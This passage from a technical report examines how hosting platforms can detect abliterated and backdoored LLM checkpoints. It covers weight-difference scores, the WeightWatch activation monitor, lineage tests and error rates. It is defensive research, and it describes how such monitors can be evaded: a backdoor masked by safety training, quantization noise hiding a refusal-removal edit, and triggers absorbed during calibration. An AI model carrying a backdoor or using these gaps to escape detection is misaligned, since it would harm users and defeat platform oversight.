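When Hurtado subtracted the wrong base from the abliterated Qwen3 chat model, its E1 fell only to 0.77. By the earlier estimate, chat training changed the model's scored matrices about 55% as much as the edit did.

An E1 of 0.77 is hard to reconcile with the earlier example of an abliteration edit, whose norm was 1.6 percent of the base matrix's. Altaf measured a relative size of 8.4 percent for the instruction release of Qwen3-8B. A 1.6 percent edit added to that would account for only about 3 percent of the squared norm, giving an E1 of roughly 0.03. To reach 0.77, the edit would need a relative size of about 15 percent, almost ten times the example's.

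The most likely reason is that the example assumed an ordinary direction. An edit of 15 percent would mean that about 2.4 percent of the writers' squared norm lies along the refusal direction, a hundred times the average for one direction among 4,096. Hurtado may also have used another size of Qwen3, and Altaf's figure covers more than the middle writers. Even so, the result suggests that real abliteration edits can survive quantization and further training much better than the earlier calculations predict. One model isn't enough to establish a typical relative size for these edits, but anyone with an abliterated checkpoint and its base can measure that edit's size directly.

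### Singular directions as a monitor

Zhong and Raghunathan also subtract the base, but they use ΔW to decide what to watch while the model runs. Their method, WeightWatch, takes the 20 strongest output directions of each writer, or 40 per layer. For every token, it calculates the cosine between the residual stream and each direction. It records the lowest and highest cosine for each direction over ordinary conversations. If a new prompt produces a value outside that range, WeightWatch flags the prompt and, when it is only monitoring, widens the range to include the new value.

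A simple argument limits the false alarms. Among n similar prompts in random order, the last has a 1/n chance of producing the highest value on a given direction and a 1/n chance of producing the lowest. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t/n.

WeightWatch leaves out the last three layers of Llama 2-7B and monitors 40 directions in each of the other 29, or 1,160 in total. After 45,000 prompts, the limit is about 5 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan keep separate ranges for user and assistant text, which raises the limit to about 10 percent. The measured rates were below 1 percent, probably because an unusual prompt tends to be extreme on many directions at once.

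These rates are shares of prompts, so a platform can't compare them with Hurtado's 11 percent, which is a share of checkpoints. WeightWatch needs the weights of both models, a running copy of the suspect model and a large supply of realistic conversations. It can flag a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger, and if the trigger appears unnoticed during calibration, WeightWatch will treat it as normal.

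Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method mainly on published models with known backdoors and trained the fully fine-tuned models themselves. The table shows how often WeightWatch had flagged a conversation containing the trigger by the end of the model's answer.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One phrase | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Three phrases together | 100% | 0.38% |
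| LoRA | Any of three phrases | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A statement of the current year | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A topic | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One phrase | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two phrases together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two phrases | 93.3% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | One phrase | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan's summary figure of 93 to 100 percent leaves out their weakest LoRA result. They attribute that result to the triggers "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appear in ordinary conversations and so widen the normal range. When they trained a new version with three made-up phrases, the rate rose only to 69.7 percent, so common trigger words can explain little of the shortfall. However, the new model's answers were sometimes incoherent, which complicates the comparison.

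A poorly trained backdoor can be harder to detect than a well-trained one. In an earlier version of the full fine-tuning experiment, Zhong and Raghunathan used a small dataset of uneven quality, and the models became incoherent. WeightWatch flagged 99, 56 and 73 percent of triggered conversations for the three designs. After they rebuilt the dataset, it flagged 100, 100 and 93 percent.

### A backdoor buried under safety training

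The five reinforcement learning models are a real example of a harmful change mixed with a harmless one. Zhong and Raghunathan subtracted pretrained Llama 2-7B from each, so ΔW contained both the training to refuse harmful requests and the backdoor that cancels those refusals. For comparison, they ran the base and altered models on the same prompts and flagged prompts where the activations differed by an unusually large amount. This simpler test detected between 11.5 and 97.4 percent of triggered prompts, depending on the model, while WeightWatch detected at least 98.7 percent in all five.

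Zhong and Raghunathan think the simpler test fails because safety training also changes the activations, in some models more than the backdoor does. Individual directions can distinguish the two changes even when their total size can't. In one model, a direction from the fifth layer's attention output matrix cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. That direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, so E1, which uses only the strongest, would have missed it, as would an auditor who read the top four. Directions in other matrices might still have revealed the backdoor.

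Subtracting the base weights also mattered. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the altered weights instead of from ΔW, detection was still perfect for two of the five models but fell to 6 or 7 percent of triggered prompts for two others. They suspect that patterns left over from the random starting weights obscured the backdoor.

WeightWatch also responds to new behaviour that isn't harmful. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to three models that other researchers had trained to forget a topic or to stop producing harmful content. It flagged 36 to 95 percent of the conversations about the removed material. These models had become safer or less knowledgeable, but ΔW contained directions for the change, as it does for a backdoor.

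### What the directions of commercial models describe

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for unknown changes in the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They subtracted the weights of each model's pretrained base and ran one million conversations. For each end of every direction, they asked another language model to summarize ten extreme conversations in at most ten words. They then searched the summaries for topics.

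About 5 percent of the summaries for Qwen and Llama mentioned refusals, compared with 1.6 percent for OLMo. Qwen had 26 summaries about emoji, while the other two had three between them. Qwen also used emoji most often when answering 50 suitable prompts, in 50 percent of its answers, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. All three models also had directions associated with writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

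OLMo's training data are public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check what the summaries missed. Political content made up 3.7 percent of a sample of OLMo's supervised training data, yet no summary mentioned politics. Midjourney accounted for about 0.1 percent but appeared in three summaries. The number of directions about a topic is therefore a poor guide to how much training data covered it.

A summary can omit a topic even when a direction responds to it. For one Llama direction, two of the ten extreme conversations were about Chinese politics and the rest covered unrelated subjects. A summary without a word limit mentioned the politics, but the ten-word version mentioned only sentences that broke off in the middle. An auditor looking for a rare harmful topic could miss it in the same way.

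The audit described each model's training but did not judge whether the model was harmful, so it provides no false-positive rate for checkpoints. When Bao and colleagues turned WeightWatch's directions into a weight-only score for harmful training, the score performed only slightly better than chance. The directions are more useful for deciding what to test than for accepting or rejecting an upload.

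### Parents and children among 176 checkpoints

Before screening an upload, a platform has to know which checkpoint to subtract. Li and colleagues developed a test for this, Witness Overlap, which decides which of two related checkpoints came first. They used 16 base models and 160 descendants from more than 80 organizations. They took the family relationships from Hugging Face and collected fine-tunes in order of downloads, so popular uploads are overrepresented.

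The test adds a third checkpoint from the same family, the witness. Suppose a base has two children with updates u and v. From the base, the directions to the two children are u and v, which are usually almost perpendicular. From the first child, the direction to the base is −u and the direction to the second child is v − u. Both contain −u, so they overlap. If q is the length of u divided by the length of v, and c is the cosine between u and v, then the two overlaps are

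from the base: c

from the first child: (q − c) / √(q² + 1 − 2qc).

For perpendicular updates of equal length, the overlap is 0 when measured from the base and 0.71 when measured from the child. The test labels the checkpoint with the lower overlap as the parent, and this label is correct whenever c is less than q/2. In the 160 real parent–child pairs, the average overlap was 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child.

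Li and colleagues identified the parent correctly in 95.3 percent of cases with a single witness and in 99.4 percent when they averaged over all available witnesses. Choosing the checkpoint with the smaller weight norm as the parent was correct in only 76.9 percent of cases.

Some of the errors involve uploads that a platform would also have trouble scoring. One apparent fine-tune of SmolLM2-360M is probably just a format conversion, since its title mentions Apple's MLX format and its update in the failed cases was more than two million times smaller than the witness's. Two GPT-2 descendants, a Malayalam model and one for children's stories, had updates with a cosine of 0.96, although nothing in their names connects them. Li and colleagues don't explain this pair. If both developers had started from new random weights much smaller than GPT-2's, each ΔW would consist mostly of the original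 GPT-2 weights with their signs reversed, which would produce a cosine that high. GPT-2 would then be the wrong base on record for both models.

### Merges, INT8 copies and lineage

To test whether merging hides a model's ancestry, Li and colleagues merged pairs of released descendants with TIES and SLERP. With one witness, they correctly placed the base before the merge in about 97 percent of cases for TIES and 96 percent for SLERP. With all witnesses, accuracy was between 97.5 and 100 percent. They didn't try to identify the models that went into each merge.

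The test succeeds on merges because a merge contains parts of two updates, both nearly perpendicular to the witness's, and so still looks like another child of the base. It would look the same if one of the merged models were harmful. The 176 checkpoints include a SmolLM2 fine-tune with "Uncensored" in its name, and the test treats it like any other descendant.

For the INT8 test, Li and colleagues rounded each matrix to 8 bits with a single step size and converted it back to floating point. When they did this to every checkpoint in three families, they still identified all three bases and, with all witnesses, all 37 parent–child directions. When they rounded only the child, accuracy with one witness rose from 94.0 to 99.25 percent.

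Rounding helps because the child's rounding error is part of both differences measured from the child, which increases their overlap. When the differences are measured from the parent, the error appears in only one and is nearly perpendicular to the other, so the overlap stays small. Random noise has the same effect. When Li and colleagues added noise ten times as large as a GPT-2 child's update, single-witness accuracy rose from 87.8 to 100 percent.

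That noise makes up 99 percent of the squared norm of ΔW. If the original update had been a rank-one abliteration, E1 would have fallen from 1 to about 0.01. The change that made the child's ancestry easier to recognize would have hidden the edit from a platform that relied on E1. A platform therefore can't assume that its screening scores survive merging or quantization just because its lineage tests do.

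Pruning can also make lineage tests unreliable. Li and colleagues pruned the smallest 10 percent of weights from every GPT-2 descendant but left the base unchanged. Accuracy with one witness and the plain cosine fell from 87.8 to 53.3 percent, and pruning 30 percent reduced it to 17.8 percent, far below chance. Fine-tunes of the same base share many of the same small weights, so pruning probably changed all the descendants in similar ways. Their updates from the base then overlapped, and the test identified the parent as a child. When only the child was pruned, the test still worked with all witnesses, even at 50 percent pruning.

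### What released checkpoints add to controlled experiments

Released checkpoints include mistakes and combinations that laboratory collections leave out, such as format conversions listed as fine-tunes, doubtful base models and harmless edits with a surprisingly high E1. They also combine many changes, so if a merge scores higher than a plain fine-tune, the cause may be the merging, the models that were merged, the base or earlier training. Controlled experiments can separate these causes by changing one at a time.

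The labels are also weaker, because a guard model can recognize an uncensored model from its answers but needs the trigger to detect a backdoor. The backdoored models in the WeightWatch tests are public, but researchers built them for testing and knew their triggers, so the tests don't show how often popular uploads contain hidden backdoors or how many a platform would miss. Hurtado scored only E1 among the weight-only measures, so the audit doesn't show whether TRACE or norm rescaling would work better on real uploads.

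The INT8 test by Li and colleagues combines the strengths of both approaches. They scored released checkpoints, which have varied histories, before and after one known change. Someone could do the same with Hurtado's 94 checkpoints by quantizing them to 4 bits and measuring E1 again. Any change in E1 would come from the rounding alone, but the behavioural labels would need to be rechecked, since rounding can change what a model refuses.

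## Estimating error rates for a mixed collection of checkpoints

Hurtado reports an 11 percent false-positive rate, measured on 37 harmless fine-tunes and merges. A hosting site also receives quantized files and adapters, and probably far more harmless uploads than harmful ones. Both affect how many of its flags will be wrong, so the site can't adopt a published rate without knowing what its own collection contains.

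### How common each kind is on Hugging Face

For *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected the records of 2,556,240 Hugging Face models on 3 February 2026. They read each model's parent and type of derivation from its tags, and searched other metadata fields when the tags didn't include a parent. This gave a usable link to a parent for 750,495 models, or 29 percent. After removing anomalous links, they counted four kinds of derived model.

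| Kind | Number | Share of the four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 270,177 | 41.4% |
| Fine-tunes | 243,502 | 37.3% |
| Quantized files | 124,908 | 19.1% |
| Merges | 14,455 | 2.2% |

They also list 61,386 base models, which makes the total exceed the 685,139 models in their network by 29,289. The base-model count probably repeats the 29,286 models that have both a parent and descendants, since their number nearly matches the excess. This double counting would not affect the shares in the table.

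These counts cover the whole site, including image models. Horwitz and colleagues found that quantized files made up less than 0.15 percent of the vision models in their sample, and that merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Quantized files and merges therefore probably make up larger shares of a platform that hosts only language models than the table shows.

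Missing metadata is a bigger problem. Some of the 71 percent of models without a usable link are originals with no parent, but many are derived models whose uploaders left the field empty. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) notes that the field is optional and that Hugging Face doesn't verify it. Studies disagree about how many models lack a model card, the page that describes a model. Horwitz and colleagues say more than half, while *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reports about a third of 1.86 million models.

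The documented models are not a random sample either. Laufer and colleagues found that models with recorded relatives almost always have a model card, and that the cards of about 30 percent of derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appeared on the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not merges or quantized files, so the recorded mix of these types may partly reflect which software fills in the metadata.

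More than half of the 317,133 language models studied in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) didn't state how they had been derived, so the researchers trained classifiers to predict this from each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. This raised the number of derivation chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. Fine-tuning had been substantially under-reported, and with the predicted labels included it became the most common pattern, at 57 percent. Some of the predicted labels will be wrong.

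A single label also can't describe a model with a long history. In more than 400,000 documented relationships, Horwitz and colleagues found that 99.41 percent of quantized models had no recorded descendants, so quantization is nearly always the last step. The earlier steps vary, with only 55 percent of language models one step from the original base and over 5 percent at least five steps away. A file labeled "quantized" may be a compressed copy of the base or of a merge of several fine-tunes, and the two can get very different screening scores.

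A platform may also care more about downloads than about files. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 models accounted for almost half of all downloads from Hugging Face. One account, lmstudio-community, which mainly republishes other developers' models in quantized form, received 16.4 percent of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. An error rate weighted by downloads could therefore depend heavily on how the score handles quantized files, even though they are a minority of uploads.

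### Why a rate changes with the mix

A collection's false-positive rate is a weighted average:

overall false-positive rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …,

where each w is the share of one kind among the harmless checkpoints and each f is the false-positive rate for that kind. The detection rate works the same way, with shares taken among the harmful checkpoints. The two sets of shares can differ, for example if people distribute uncensored models mainly as quantized files.

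The next table uses invented numbers for a score that behaves like E1, with one threshold for all checkpoints. For simplicity, the harmful and harmless checkpoints have the same shares.

| Kind | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Share in a test set | Share on a platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tunes | 5% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Adapters added to the weights | 20% | 90% | 20% | 30% |
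| Merges | 20% | 70% | 10% | 5% |
| Quantized files | 1% | 20% | 0% | 35% |

On the test set, the false-positive rate is 3.5 + 4 + 2 = 9.5 percent and the detection rate is 88 percent. On the platform, the false-positive rate is 8.9 percent, but the detection rate is only 64.5 percent. Because rounding noise lowers E1, quantized files produce few false alarms and many misses. Tracking only false alarms would therefore not reveal the drop in detection.

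A size score would fail in the opposite direction, because nearly every 4-bit file would exceed the threshold if the platform subtracted a full-precision base. If the other false-positive rates stayed the same, the overall rate would be 43.5 percent, with quantized files contributing 35 percentage points.

With the same formula, the published audit gives only a wide range for the false-positive rate across Hugging Face. Hurtado's combined score, with its threshold set on all 94 checkpoints, flagged 3 of 26 harmless fine-tunes and 2 of 9 merges. Weighted by Wei and colleagues' shares, these two kinds contribute 4.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Adapters and quantized files make up the other 60.5 percent of derived models, and the audit reports no separate rate for either. The overall rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.8 to 65 percent, and that range ignores the uncertainty in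 the two measured rates.

The mix of checkpoints also changes over time. Longpre and colleagues report that the use of quantization grew roughly fivefold between 2020 and 2025. So a platform would have to recalculate its error rates regularly, even if it never changed its score or threshold.

### How many flags are right

The share of flags that are right depends on how rare harmful checkpoints are. Suppose that 1 percent of 10,000 uploads are harmful and that the combined score performs as it did on held-out model families, detecting 90 percent of harmful checkpoints and wrongly flagging 11 percent of harmless ones. The platform then flags 90 of the 100 harmful checkpoints and 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of its 1,179 flags, or under 8 percent, are right.

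The 95 percent interval for the false-positive rate runs from 3 to 22 percent, and the result changes a great deal within it.

| False-positive rate | Hits | Misses | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | 10 | 297 | 23.3% |
| 11% | 90 | 10 | 1,089 | 7.6% |
| 22% | 90 | 10 | 2,178 | 4.0% |

Varying the detection rate across its interval, 81 to 96 percent, matters much less. At a false positive rate of 11 percent, between 6.9 and 8.1 percent of flags would be correct. With E1 alone, whose held-out detection rate was 72 percent, the platform would get 72 hits, 28 misses and the same 1,089 false flags.

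In Hurtado's own collection, 57 of 94 checkpoints were harmful. With a 90 percent detection rate and an 11 percent false positive rate, about 93 percent of flags on that collection would be correct. Both rates are the same on the platform, but it has 99 harmless checkpoints for every harmful one.

Screening is still useful to the platform. Of the 8,821 checkpoints that pass, 10 (about 0.11 percent) are harmful, compared with 1 percent of all uploads. A reviewer will find one harmful checkpoint in every 13 flagged, instead of one in every 100 chosen at random.

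The 1 percent is an assumption, and the true figure depends on what a platform counts as harmful. For abliteration, Hurtado cites more than 1,000 released checkpoints made with the tool Heretic. That would be about 0.4 percent of the 243,502 fine-tunes that Wei and colleagues counted, not counting models made with other tools. Nobody has a comparable figure for hidden backdoors. If 0.1 percent of uploads were harmful, fewer than 1 percent of flagged uploads would be harmful.

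If 1 percent of checkpoints are harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent for half the flags to be right. Confirming a rate that low takes a lot of data. A test with no false positives on 37 harmless checkpoints would give a 95 percent upper confidence limit of 7.8 percent for the true rate. Getting that limit below 1 percent takes 299 harmless checkpoints with no false positives.

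Hurtado chose the threshold that maximizes the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which gives a percentage point of either the same weight. If 1 percent of 10,000 uploads are harmful, one point of detection is a single checkpoint and one point of false positives is 99. The rule is therefore the best choice only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false flag. That could be reasonable for a backdoor in a popular model, but a platform that considers a miss only ten times as bad should set a higher threshold and accept more misses.

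### Checkpoints that get no score

The calculation so far assumes that every upload gets a score, but the platform may not know an upload's base or may no longer be able to obtain it. Horwitz and colleagues found that 1,612 of 33,870 source models had been deleted, and that 3,038 references still pointed to one of them, a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In other cases, the platform has the base but can't read the upload's file format or pair its matrices with the base's.

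Bin Adil and Aamir's test shows how excluding models affects a reported result. Their tool identifies a model's parent from samples of its weights, and they tested it on 15 models with well-documented parents. It ranked the correct parent first for 13 of them, with an AUROC of 1.0 on those 13. They evaluated the other two separately: SOLAR, whose added layers prevent the comparison, and a GPTQ file whose packed 4-bit weights the tool doesn't unpack. They state this openly, but the AUROC alone doesn't show that the tool gives a usable answer for 13 of 15 models, or 87 percent. The tool also couldn't read four of the 41 base models they had planned to include, because those models were published only in an older file format.

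Suppose that a fifth of the harmful uploads and a fifth of the harmless ones in the earlier example get no score, and that the usual rates hold for the rest. The platform then detects 72 of the 80 scored harmful checkpoints and flags 871 of the 7,920 scored harmless ones. Its policy determines what happens to the other 2,000 uploads.

| Treatment of unscored checkpoints | Harmful checkpoints stopped | Harmless checkpoints stopped |
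|---|---|---|
| Leave them out of the calculation | 90% | 11% |
| Pass them all | 72% | 8.8% |
| Hold them all for review | 92% | 28.8% |

No policy achieves the rates in the first row. If the platform passes the unscored files, its detection rate is far below 90 percent, and if it holds them, its false-positive rate is far above 11 percent. Holding a random selection doesn't help, because the platform would have to hold nine tenths of the unscored files to stop 90 harmful checkpoints, and that would also stop 26.8 percent of the harmless checkpoints.

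Another reason that excluding unscored files makes both the detection rate and the false-positive rate look better is that these files often have unusual formats, rounding or architectures, which also make scores unreliable. Excluding them removes difficult cases from both the harmful and harmless groups. If the platform later adds support for GPTQ files, its average detection rate could fall and its false-positive rate could rise, even though it would be screening more of its uploads.

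A platform should therefore report how many harmful and harmless test checkpoints it flagged, passed and could not score, with the reason for each missing score. Anyone can then calculate the rates for either policy. The platform should not record a missing score as zero or "no match". Bin Adil and Aamir's tool returned "no match" for SOLAR with a warning about its layer count. Without the warning, a platform could have concluded that SOLAR was an original model.

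### One threshold or several

The simplest rule applies the same threshold to every upload. To calibrate it, the platform needs a sample of harmless checkpoints with the same mix of kinds as its uploads. It doesn't need to know what kind each new upload is, which helps when many labels are missing. However, the errors may fall mostly on one group. If merges are 5 percent of harmless uploads and the platform flags a fifth of them and no other harmless uploads, its overall false-positive rate is only 1 percent, but people who publish harmless merges will have a fifth of them held back.

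If the platform sets a separate threshold for each kind of checkpoint, it can give every kind the same false-positive rate. The overall false-positive rate then stays at that value when the mix changes, such as when quantized files become more common. The overall detection rate still depends on the mix, because a threshold high enough to avoid flagging most harmless merges may miss many harmful ones.

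Separate thresholds need much more calibration data. If a platform sets the threshold at the highest score among n harmless checkpoints, a new harmless checkpoint of the same kind will exceed it with probability 1/(n + 1). Hurtado's nine merges would give an average rate of 10 percent, and lowering it to 1 percent would take 99 merges. With four kinds of checkpoint and five base models, the platform would need 1,980 harmless examples to set the thresholds, and about 6,000 to confirm that each rate is below 1 percent. Rescaling each ΔW to a common norm could make some kinds similar enough to share a threshold, but the platform would have to test this.

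The platform also has to identify each checkpoint's kind correctly, ideally from the files rather than the uploader's label. This can fail for the same reasons as the score. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool may label a 4-bit copy of a base as a fine-tune, because rounding noise and light training change the weights by similar amounts. It also mislabeled a Llama 2 fine-tune whose weights had hardly moved as a quantized copy. With a size score, applying the fine-tune threshold to a clean 4-bit copy would certainly cause a false alarm.

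The third option is to refer an upload to behavioural tests when its kind has no reliable threshold. The platform then needs no calibration data for the weight score on that kind, but it needs the error rates of the behavioural test. In the example with 2,000 unscored uploads, it would test those and the 943 flagged ones, which together make up less than a third of the collection.

| Rule | Calibration data | Main weakness |
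|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Harmless examples in the platform's own proportions | Both rates change with the mix |
| A threshold for each kind | At least 99 harmless examples per kind and base for a 1% rate | Needs the correct kind for every upload |
| Referral to behavioural tests | Harmful and harmless models with known behaviour | Cannot find a backdoor without its trigger |

Behavioural tests can also help separate correct flags from false ones, though not for suspected backdoors. Suppose, again with invented rates, that a set of harmful prompts identifies 95 percent of uncensored models and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, and that its errors are unrelated to those of the weight score. Applied to the 1,179 flagged checkpoints from the first example, it would confirm the flags on about 86 harmful checkpoints and 22 harmless ones, so 80 percent of the confirmed flags would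 be right.

A platform could combine these rules by setting separate thresholds for the few common kinds where it has at least a hundred harmless examples, and referring everything else.

### An experiment that would measure the rates

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of checkpoint requires error rates for each kind, and existing studies report only a few of them. Researchers could measure the rest by applying the same conversions to every model in one set of harmless and harmful fine-tunes.

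A test set might start with 20 harmful and 20 harmless fine-tunes from several base models. The harmful group should include abliterated models, models trained to comply with harmful requests, and models with known backdoors. Each harmful model needs a harmless counterpart made the same way, such as a model trained on the same prompts with refusals as answers. Some of the harmless models should also have extra safety training.

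The experiment could use six conversions: added vocabulary, further harmless training, a merge with a harmless model, duplicated layers, reordered parameters and 4-bit quantization. Applying every combination to 40 fine-tunes would give 64 versions of each, or 2,560 checkpoints. Quantization should come last, as it nearly always does on Hugging Face. Testing only the original, the single conversions and all pairs would reduce this to 22 versions per fine-tune, or 880 checkpoints. Most conversions need no training, so the further training would probably take most of the computing time. Adding GPTQ and AWQ as alternatives to the first quantizer would double the full design to 5,120 checkpoints.

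The researchers would also convert each untouched base model to measure the score that conversion alone produces. They would score every quantized version against both a full-precision base and one quantized in the same way, and record each missing score as a separate result. They would have to retest every version's behaviour, since a checkpoint that conversion has made harmless should not count as a miss.

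Comparing each model with itself before and after a conversion largely removes the differences between training runs, so even 20 models per group could reveal a large effect. Testing models that have been through more than one conversion shows whether the effects add up. Suppose the score detects all 20 harmful originals, 18 after merging and 18 after quantization. If the effects added, it would detect 16 after both. If it detects only nine, rates for single conversions poorly predict those for models that have been through several.

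However, the 64 versions of one fine-tune are not independent observations. If none of the 20 harmless fine-tunes gives a false positive after a particular conversion, the true false positive rate for that conversion could still be as high as 14 percent. The experiment would therefore show which conversions need their own threshold or a referral, and the platform could spend its larger calibration budget on those.

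To turn the results into an overall rate, the platform would still need to know what share of its uploads is of each kind. It could draw a random sample and work out each model's history by hand. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to do similar work for 2,875 popular models because the metadata often lacked the details. A sample of 400 uploads would estimate a share of 20 percent to within about four percentage points.
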